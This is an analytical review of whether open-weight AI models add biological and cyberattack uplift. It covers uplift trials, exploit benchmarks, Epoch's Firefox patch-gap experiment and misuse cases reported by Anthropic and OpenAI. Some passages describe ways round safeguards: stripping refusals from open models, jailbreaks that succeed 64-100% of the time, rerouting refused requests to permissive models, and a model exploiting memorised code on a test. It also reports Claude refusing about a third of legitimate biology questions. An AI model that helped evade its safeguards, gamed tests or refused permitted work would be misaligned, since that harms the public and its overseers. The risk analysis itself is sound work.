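*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with some university-level biology may gain more from AI models than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 model proposed changes that made one routine procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient when human scientists carried them out. This shows that a model's advice can work very well when trained people follow it, but the experiment doesn't measure uplift, because it compared procedures, not people with and without a model.

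Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed how much the models helped with growing cells. But all their participants were near-beginners, so the comparison is weak evidence about trained biologists. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of trained biologists, although they are closer than beginners to being able to make a weapon.

### What the trials show about open-weight models

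Almost all these trials used closed models. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is still relevant to open-weight models because the filters were off, so participants had roughly the help that an equally capable open-weight model would have given them. The best open-weight models of late 2026 probably match or beat the closed models in that trial at answering biology questions. The trial's result is therefore a fair first guess at how much these open-weight models help novices, though they may help more. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the result as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 to compare with later trials.

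No laboratory trial with a 2026 model seems to have been published yet. Apart from the 2023 hackathon with Llama 2, only one human trial of open-weight models seems to have published results. In that trial, in 2026, Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used a pre-release version of the company's own Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Neither group had any other sources.

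Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. The average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total. Nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it can't support the company's conclusion that neither model offers material uplift to novices. It does suggest that most untrained people can't get a usable plan from either model in an afternoon.

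The score of 56 could be a fluke, but the best results may matter more than the average for judging the risk of misuse. If a model helps one novice in ten a great deal and the rest not at all, the typical score will be zero, but the model may still be dangerous.

Refusals may also explain some of the zeros. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests and Kimi K3 refused no more than 36%. An attacker would remove the refusals first, but Reflection AI doesn't describe doing so before the trial.

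Even so, Kimi K3 was a better comparison than a search engine for the company's decision about releasing Beam. Testing whether open weights undermine the safeguards on closed models would require another control group, using a closed model with its normal protections. No published laboratory trial seems to have included such a group.

The study led by Scale AI gives some idea of what such a group might have achieved in 2025. Its participants used mostly closed models, and 89.6% of those with access to the models did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. An equally capable open-weight model might therefore have added little. But the tasks were test questions, which look less suspicious than a real attacker's requests. Also, only 11% of participants used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stronger biology safeguards halfway through the study.

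A trial with the right control group would also have to be very large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 7% of novices complete a laboratory project with a safeguarded closed model and 9% with an open-weight one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 2,900 people in each group, nearly 40 times as many as in the largest trial so far. Recording progress through intermediate steps would reduce that number, but researchers would then have to estimate how much more likely a novice who gets further is to finish.

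## Cyberattacks: what open models add

Biology trials need human volunteers because a chatbot can't grow cells, but most cyber evaluations don't use them. Testers connect a model to a computer, give it a target and check whether its attack works. If it does, the model has produced an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow. Anyone with a copy of that code can run it, including people who couldn't have written it.

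The argument from published literature is weaker here, because flaws that nobody has noticed haven't been published. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic researcher set the open-weight GLM-5.3 to work on a web browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into an exploit that could read the files of anyone who visited a malicious page. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, claims that its systems, with help from Chinese security teams, found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Only 53 were public when the company announced them, so outsiders couldn't check most of the claim.

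A model can also correct its mistakes more easily in software than a novice can in a laboratory. Code that fails often does so at once, and the model can read the error and try something else. In the earlier example of a 20-step plan, a novice following a model that was right 95% of the time had a 36% chance of a sound plan. If the model can test each step and try once more when it fails, the chance rises to

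(1 − 0.05²)²⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%

This optimistically assumes that the model detects every failure and that its second try is independent of its first. But the improvement comes entirely from feedback, which is slow and often ambiguous in a laboratory.

The argument that open models add little because the information is already public partly holds for cyberattacks. Many break-ins use old flaws that the victim never fixed, and attackers can already download tools to exploit them. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that, even without models like Mythos, researchers can find many of the bugs those models find.

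Some apparent discoveries also depend on published code. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original program can notice what the testers changed, but that doesn't help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Such tests therefore probably overstate how well models find new flaws, although in some runs the model had already found the flaw and used its memory only to confirm it.

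### Finding a flaw, building an exploit, completing an attack

A flaw is only a mistake in a program. To exploit it, someone has to write code that reliably takes advantage of the mistake and gets past the protections in browsers and operating systems. To complete an attack, they then have to get that code to a victim, avoid detection and take something of value.

Much of the argument over Claude Mythos in spring 2026 confused finding flaws with writing exploits. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs but not uniquely good at it. He said it was really good at writing working exploits. Sceptics showed that eight older open-weight models could find the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos had found. They had a point about finding flaws, but their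 result was little evidence of whether those models could build an exploit.

That matters because exploit writers are scarce. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026) covers attacks on publicly known flaws that some users haven't fixed. It acknowledges that attackers also need time and resources to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but building the exploit was historically the step that depended most on rare expertise.

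As in the earlier biology example, help makes the most difference with the step attackers are least likely to manage. If it raised a gang's chance of having an exploit for the current browser from 2% to 50% (invented figures), the whole attack would be 25 times as likely to succeed, if nothing else changed. A gang that gets in with stolen passwords would gain nothing, because it doesn't need a browser exploit.

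The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks such gangs could also gain from a model that helps with many ordinary tasks, because one person could then supervise several hacking agents at once on hardware nobody else monitors. This worries him more than help with any one skill, because he doubts that a shortage of one holds back most of the criminal economy, where people already buy and sell access, payment services and hacking tools. On his account, a test of exploit building could miss much of what an open model adds to everyday crime, which would be more attacks of a familiar kind. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that other security researchers have similar worries about GLM-5.2, partly because it cost about half as much to run as its closed rivals.

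### Kimi K3 in July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on building exploits and on attacking a network. To test exploit building, they used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The testers supply the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find it. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes, which amounts to a full exploit.

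Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 built no full exploits, while the leading models built 20 out of 41 on average. An attacker without expertise can't do anything with half an exploit, so the lack of full exploits matters more than the 32% when judging the risk from novices. The 32% matters more for specialists, who might be able to finish what the model started.

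The model failed all 41 attempts but might still succeed occasionally. If its true success rate were 7%, it would fail all 41 about one time in 20.

The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models finished in six or seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack but gives only a rough idea of how often.

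AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They also noted that the simulation was easy because it had no defenders or security software, didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and deliberately included a path to the goal. Those conditions are far from those at a well-run company but closer to those at a dental practice with one part-time IT contractor, and a criminal who doesn't care whom he robs can look for victims like that. If he had access to 50 such networks and the model succeeded a tenth of the time, he could expect five successful attacks.

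The comparison with American models needs care because the testers switched off the filters around those models to measure their full capabilities, while the public gets the filtered versions.

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on these cyber tests, and The Decoder offers a possible reason. An American official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little about exploits. If this is right, the closed model's safeguards also limited what the open model learned from it. The explanation is speculative, and even if it is correct, another developer could train a model for hacking skills directly.

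### GLM-5.3 in August and September

Axios reports that Z.ai let GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws in controlled environments. The company announced the model on 14 August. It kept the same base model as GLM-5.2 and only expanded the later stages of training. By its own figures, the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and the number of tasks completed within a two-hour limit on a related test rose from 29 to 105.

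Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. Its results suggest that the right training can greatly improve an open model's cyber ability after release, at least when the developer has Z.ai's expertise and computing power. OpenAI's earlier retraining of gpt-oss had suggested that such gains would be small, because it barely improved the model's hacking. Later training may therefore raise a model's cyber ability further above its level at release than the gpt-oss study implied.

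Kumari reports that on 17 September CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the American frontier on its combined cyber tests. Some of the American models in CAISI's comparison were open only to vetted users. For an attacker who would fail the vetting, the closed alternatives to GLM-5.3 were weaker or better guarded, so a model months behind the frontier could still be the best available.

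Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue that the abilities that led the company to restrict Claude Mythos Preview in April have since become available to everyone. The table compares their main result with the July one.

| Model | Tested by | Full exploits on ExploitBench | Share of attempts |
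|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | AISI and CAISI | 0 of 41 | 0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | AISI and CAISI | 0 of 41 | 0% |
| Leading American closed models, July 2026 | AISI and CAISI | 20 of 41 on average | 49% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | Anthropic | 50 of 410 | 12% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Anthropic | 56 of 410 | 14% |

The difference between 50 and 56 could easily be due to chance, so on this test GLM-5.3 was about equal to Mythos Preview, the model that caused the alarm in April. But Mythos Preview was five months old by then, and the leading closed models in July seem to have been far ahead of it, although the testers' set-ups may have differed.

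The share of attempts that succeeded also doesn't show how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 could exploit. The 410 attempts were presumably ten at each of the 41 flaws. The 50 successes could then come from as few as five flaws, each exploited on all ten attempts. If the model instead had the same 12% chance of success on every attempt at every flaw, it would exploit about 73% of the flaws, or 30 of the 41, at least once in ten attempts. An attacker who can retry would be much better off in the second case.

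Anthropic also ran a private test of 100 tasks in which the model has to seize control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos at 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. On its own, the difference between four successes and none could easily be luck, but it is more convincing alongside the ExploitBench results, where GLM-5.3 also succeeded and earlier open models didn't.

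The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash did well on an easier task. A researcher gave it public information about two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. An exploit like this works only on machines whose owners haven't installed the fixes, but there are usually many such machines.

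Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and tested both models itself. It also emphasised how easily attackers could get around GLM-5.3's refusals. In its simulated tests, they succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, depending on the technique, while the same attempts failed against Claude.

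But the central finding doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. CAISI's results were broadly similar, and Z.ai's own claims are at least as strong, though it too benefits from a reputation for capable models. Irregular had previously seen GLM-5.2 fail every scenario in a set of long attacks. It tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios that required several dependent stages, and the new model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines, repaired its own tools and extracted the target data. It never finished the other ten, so it was still an unreliable attacker. However, closed models had begun to make similar progress only in December 2025.

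### Epoch's patch-gap experiment

When a company fixes a flaw in open-source software, it usually publishes the corrected code before the new version reaches users. This delay is called the patch gap. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, tries to keep attackers from noticing such fixes by describing them as ordinary improvements. But anyone can still read the code and work out the flaw in the old version, which users are still running.

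Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. The researchers imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. They gave the model a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day that version was released. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It had to pick out the changes that mattered for security, choose which flaws to use and build a web page that would steal a file from any visitor's computer, without the visitor clicking on anything.

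It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each version stayed current for a little under a week on average, so an attacker who started on release day and needed the full 48 hours would have had between four and five days to use the result. People who update late would be exposed for longer.

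The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including early trials and a realistic offline copy of the internet environment the model needed. That is about $17,000 for each of the six releases. A real attacker could work online and avoid some of this expense, but would probably need more than one attempt to get the set-up right. A criminal group could afford either $1,000 or $17,000. If 10,000 people visited the page, a $17,000 exploit would cost $1.70 per visitor.

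The experiment is a good test of counterfactual availability because it separates access to information from the skill to use it. Mozilla had published every fix, so by the standard of the 2023 debate, the model had no information that an attacker couldn't also get. But few attackers could have used that information, because they would have had to recognise a disguised fix among many routine changes, work backwards to the flaw and then defeat the browser's other protections. In one attempt, GLM-5.3 found a way to read and alter the browser's memory, but this didn't give it the file, so it kept diagnosing crashes and adding stages to the attack until it reached the file.

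How much GLM-5.3 added still depends on what the attacker would have used instead. The gain is enormous for an amateur who would otherwise be reading the code alone, while an experienced exploit writer mainly saves time and money. In Anthropic's June study, Mythos Preview had already turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes into working exploits, but only selected partners could use it. Anthropic's public models also built some exploits with their safeguards switched off, so the gain over a closed model depends on how well those safeguards hold. The gain over older open-weight models is probably large, because neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 could build a full exploit in July, even when the testers supplied the flaw. Running GLM-5.2 on the same six Firefox versions would settle that comparison.

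Six out of six sounds far better than Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18, but the two aren't comparable. GLM-5.3 could choose among all the fixes waiting for a release and needed only one that worked. Suppose that ten fixes are waiting and the model has a 20% chance with each. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%

A model can therefore fail at most individual flaws and still break nearly every release.

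The six successes weren't independent of one another, either. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from a published fix with the same second flaw, which nobody had made public. Published fixes alone weren't enough for those attacks. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Similar attacks will now need a replacement for it, so six out of six may overstate how reliably the method would work on later versions.

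GLM-5.3 failed to break Chrome, although Epoch spent about another $100,000 trying. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot planned to publish in early November. Anthropic's cheap Chrome exploit is consistent with this result, because it used known flaws and would have worked only on an out-of-date copy. Still, the failure shows how much the target matters, since the same model broke another major browser six times at a similar total cost.

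None of the providers, including Z.ai's own service, refused the requests. Epoch had described the work as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. Someone repeating the attack might not need to run the model on their own hardware, so the hardware cost of a large model may offer much less protection than it seems to.

### Lambert's prediction and "Black October"

In April, Nathan Lambert called the fear of an open Mythos misguided. By early October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for anyone to download for more than a month, he argued that events were proving him right. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that caused the alarm, and that there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself with open weights in April.

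He still expected a clear increase in incidents, but thought it would be an acceleration of existing trends, not a sudden jump. He contrasted this with what he took to be a falsifiable prediction from the other side, that open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a scale not seen before.

His point about GLM-5.3 is reasonable evidence against an immediate disaster. If any competent criminal could have used the model to bring down hospitals and banks, somebody would probably have done so within a month, and everyone would have noticed. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had been released openly in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Attackers in April would have faced software that still had many of those flaws. The absence of such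 a disaster in September could mean that this level of ability was never very dangerous, or that the delay gave people time to make it less dangerous.

A month is also a short time in which to see harm, because an attacker has to learn to use the model, choose victims and break in, and victims often discover a theft long afterwards. Attacks can also do serious harm without crippling infrastructure. If ransomware attacks doubled, a government deciding whether to allow the next release would want to know.

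In late October people began to speak of "Black October" after a rush of disclosures of critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one at GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code. At the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to break-ins were overstretched. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, on 25 October, Lambert (2026) and his colleague Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong, and why security experts were describing the same events so differently from AI experts.

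Lambert (2026) answered in writing five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his earlier argument but said he was nervous about it, and reminded readers that he isn't a security expert. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that it might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse.

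Lambert checked whether anyone had forecast a disaster. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written only that the fallout "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz had expected attackers to learn of unknown flaws in nearly all software and wrote that "it would be chaos", which Lambert considered more reasonable. Lambert thought the chaos had so far reached companies that run large digital products, but not the public. The forecasts differ enough that events in October could refute Wiblin's without refuting the other two.

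He used Epoch's experiment to support his argument that many things must go right for an attacker. The Firefox exploit does no harm until somebody sets up a web page and gets people to visit it. But criminals have been luring people to web pages for decades, and the exploit was the hard step in such an attack.

### Tracing an attack to an open model

The October events came soon after the release of GLM-5.3, but the disclosures are poor evidence of a connection. A disclosure means only that somebody reported a flaw, and defenders were looking harder than ever. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving defenders early access to Mythos, had produced thousands of findings, and Z.ai had nearly 2,400 more waiting for the affected projects to fix them. As those became public, the number of known flaws would have risen steeply even if no attacker had used an open-weight model.

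More disclosures can still help attackers. Each published fix opens a new patch gap, and GLM-5.3 can evidently exploit some of these gaps. If defenders use closed models to find flaws faster than they can get fixes installed, attackers with open models will have more unpatched flaws to exploit. Ament and colleagues decline to say whether attackers or defenders gain overall.

The suspected theft from Binance is different because it would involve a real attacker and a real loss, one large enough to meet the billion-dollar threshold in Casper's pre-mortem. But thieves were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before language models could write code, which is why Lambert himself thinks the industry is a bad place to look for new harm from AI. To count the theft against open weights, investigators would need evidence that the thieves used an open-weight model and would have failed or stolen less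 without it, which a date in October does not provide.

Evidence of misuse is also easier to get when the model is closed. Saxe points to two reports in which Anthropic described attackers using Claude to run large parts of their operations. Anthropic could write these reports because the requests went through its own servers. OpenAI also had records of what its agents were doing when they attacked Hugging Face in July. Nobody keeps such records for a model on an attacker's own machine. Investigators may have to seize the machine or find traces of the attacker on the victim's network, and they can't tell from well-written code which model wrote it. Counts of known cases will therefore overstate the role of closed models in real attacks and understate the role of open ones.

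An example with invented figures gives an idea of how much a quiet month can tell us. Suppose that GLM-5.3 made 20 additional serious attacks possible in its first month, and that investigators had a 5% chance of tracing each one to an open-weight model by the end of it. The chance that they would trace none is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%

With 100 additional attacks, the chance of tracing none falls to 0.6%. Lambert's observation in early October would then be strong evidence against 100 such attacks but very weak evidence against 20.

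## Whether the safeguards on closed models make a difference

How much open-weight models add to the risk depends partly on how well the safeguards on closed models work. An attacker who can get past those safeguards has little reason to use an open-weight model that is six months behind the closed one. If the attacker can't get past them, the open-weight model may be the best one they can get.

The lag matters too. As in the invented example in the first section, suppose that attackers succeed 0.1% of the time with only the internet and 0.2% of the time with an open-weight model. Suppose also that a stronger closed model would raise their success rate to 0.25% if it had no safeguards. If safeguards block a share b of that extra help, attackers who use the closed model have a success rate of

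0.1% + (1 − b) × 0.15%

This equals the open-weight model's 0.2% when b is one third, so the open-weight model is the better tool only if the safeguards block more than a third of the closed model's help. If the open-weight model were further behind, with a success rate of 0.15%, the safeguards would have to block more than two thirds.

The share of help that safeguards block also varies between attackers. They may block nearly all of it for an amateur who gives up after one refusal, but very little for a state laboratory with the time and staff to get around them. An open release could then help the amateur much more than the laboratory.

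### What safeguards do

Refusals are the most visible safeguard, but others may matter more, because they make misuse slower or get the user caught.

| Purpose | Closed model | Open-weight model on the user's own hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | Trained refusals, plus filters that the developer runs | Trained refusals only |
| Make misuse slower and harder | Each attacker has to get past safeguards that the developer keeps changing | One person can remove the refusals and share the result |
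| Detect misuse | The developer can review requests and accounts | Nobody sees the requests |
| Ban and report users | Possible, though users may come back under other names | Not possible |
| Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model | Possible | Possible, and it lasts until someone retrains the model |

Safeguards on closed models sometimes fail. People can cheaply remove an open-weight model's refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models, but this doesn't matter much to someone who can alter the model itself.

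Closed models also differ in how often they refuse requests. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found that two Claude models refused about a third of legitimate biology questions, while Google's Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. An attacker needs only one strong model with weak safeguards, so an open release should be compared with the most permissive strong closed model, which may not be Claude. Refusals of harmless questions are only a rough guide to which model that is, because they don't show how a model responds to dangerous ones.

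Mahato found that Claude Opus refused riskier questions 55 percentage points more often than harmless questions on the same topics. But he didn't measure whether the refusals reduced the risk of an attack. Claude Opus also refused many harmless questions, which gives legitimate biologists a reason to use open models instead.

### The biology cases Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the most detailed public evidence about misuse of a closed model. It covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

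In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that would make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity. They described themselves as civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic investigated and discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

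The platform's operator returned within days, and later changed the service so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results.

Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The filter stopped the original requests, and one blocked application exposed a whole network, which couldn't have happened if the scientists had been running downloaded weights. But Anthropic didn't stop the research, and when Claude refused a request, its users could send it to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't say whether those models were open-weight. If they were closed, the case is evidence that attackers don't need open weights.

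In another case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its better models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company judged that these two models provided mainly clerical help.

In this case, the safeguards had apparently made the closed option worse than the open one. By May 2026 the researcher could have downloaded Kimi K2.6, which scores well above Claude Opus 4 on Epoch AI's general index. Opus 4 is the larger model released alongside Sonnet 4. Yet the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker Claude models. Perhaps the researcher was also using an open-weight model, which Anthropic couldn't have seen, or found Claude familiar and convenient. If people often stay with a familiar service even when a better model is free to download,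 open releases add less risk in practice than a comparison of the models' abilities suggests.

In the other three cases, the filters let most of the work through. One researcher used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two researchers worked on toxins and venoms, mostly for medical purposes.

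Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the filters mainly to keep novices from making known weapons with catastrophic potential. It also says a filter can't reliably detect an expert's intent. A trained scientist with a plausible purpose could therefore get a lot of help from a strong closed model, and a weaker open model would add little to that.

Anthropic now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is to limit them to vetted users. Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, also wants to restrict them to trusted researchers, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). He particularly wants to deny them to scientists in Russia, China and North Korea. If only approved scientists could use the best closed models, open releases would matter more, because an open-weight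 model of similar ability would give everyone else something they couldn't get elsewhere.

### Cyberattacks through closed models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out autonomous attacks in an espionage campaign. Anthropic caught the campaign because the attackers were using its service, but they had still found a closed model useful enough to build an operation around. Making the case public didn't deter others. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals.

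Claude's refusals worked best against obviously malicious requests. In one case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. In another, a criminal used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack more organisations. These people got dangerous help from a closed model, so an open-weight model would have added only help with the requests Claude refused, or privacy.

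Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is modest evidence that those safeguards work. However, far fewer people had access to Mythos, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Anthropic also benefits from showing that supervision works, although its list of spies and criminals who used its product reflects poorly on it.

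OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. An attacker could use a closed model for tasks that look ordinary and an open one for requests the closed model refuses. The open model might then do only a small part of the work, but the attack could still depend on that part.

### What a ban achieves

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The figure covers every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so it is weak evidence of how much dangerous misuse the company prevented.

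A ban costs a persistent group less than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group works for 21 days before each ban and needs four days to get a new account. It loses

4 ÷ (21 + 4) = 0.16, or 16%

of its time, which is a nuisance. Exposure is probably a bigger cost, because the developer may pass what it has learned to a government that can make arrests. This should worry a criminal at home more than a state employee whose government approves of the work.

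Bans also can't undo what users have already built. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on AI models on its owner's premises, which were presumably open-weight, since the owner could run them without the developer. When Anthropic banned the consultant, Claude's help with the design ended, but the system kept working. This wasn't a biological, chemical or cyber attack, but it shows why someone with full access to a better closed model might still want an open one.

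### Training a model without dangerous knowledge

A developer can't monitor how people use an open-weight model, but it can try to keep the model from learning dangerous things. The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the UK's AISI or at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They tested whether removing hazardous biology from the training data would protect a model even after someone tried to put the knowledge back.

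The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. An automatic filter flagged training documents that contained at least two terms from a list of biological words. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was between 8% and 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small AI model rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

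O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology questions from the WMDP benchmark, which cover knowledge related to biological weapons but are harmless themselves. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so the researchers left out the ones that other models could guess. On a version that didn't show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not seem to affect their general knowledge.

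The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subjects. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best existing protections. Retraining on harmless encyclopedia articles also quickly removed those other protections, which a business might do by accident, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

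O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that someone able to do 100 could almost certainly do more. They think collecting good training material would be harder. The WMDP questions and documents, a harmless substitute for such material, cost more than $200,000 to create. They also warn that other attacks would probably work better than theirs. Casper, who co-led the study, elsewhere puts the limit of current techniques at a couple of hundred steps, so the 10,000 figure is best treated as specific to these models and attacks.

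The models were also small and much weaker than those that people worry about. Anthropic got a smaller effect when it filtered the training data for its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering reduced accuracy above random guessing by a third on a test of harmful knowledge, without harming useful abilities. Differences in the filters, models or tests may explain why the effect was smaller.

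Several companies, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, say they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published exactly what it removed or how well the filtering worked. The best open-weight models still outscore expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, so any filtering of their training data left in a lot of knowledge about troubleshooting.

### When the user supplies the papers

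Filtered models can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding a technique that disrupts a model's handling of hazardous text made this harder, but none of the defences they tried withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model used in this way would give limited uplift, because someone who can find the papers can also read them. This is 1a3orn's Principle of Substitution again, with the same weakness that a novice may have the right paper and not understand it.

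The experiment can't show how much a filtered model would help such a person, because the researchers chose questions that were trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. They tested whether a model could find an answer on a page, not whether it could reconcile ten papers or work out why an experiment had failed. In the trial led by Scale AI, models didn't help novices who already had the key paper with the long virology task, which offers a little support for their view.

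Filtering should do the most good where published papers leave out something an attacker needs. If the papers contained everything, a user could give them to the filtered model and recover most of what the developer had removed. A few papers would not be enough if success depends on practical tips scattered across laboratory manuals and online discussions. People who think help with troubleshooting is the main danger therefore have the strongest reason to want filtering.

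### Removable modules

Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate scientists could use. A developer could train an unfiltered model for trusted users and a filtered one for everyone else, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. This is the research by AE Studio and Anthropic that Amodei mentioned in his July post. The method, GRAM, adds a separate compartment to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on documents about that subject, only that compartment changes. The developer can later switch the compartment off, and the model should then behave as if it had never seen those documents.

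They tried this first with children's stories, then with an 800-million-parameter model and four kinds of sensitive material: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. By switching compartments on and off, they could make the one model perform about as well as any of five models trained separately on filtered data. The approach worked for models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

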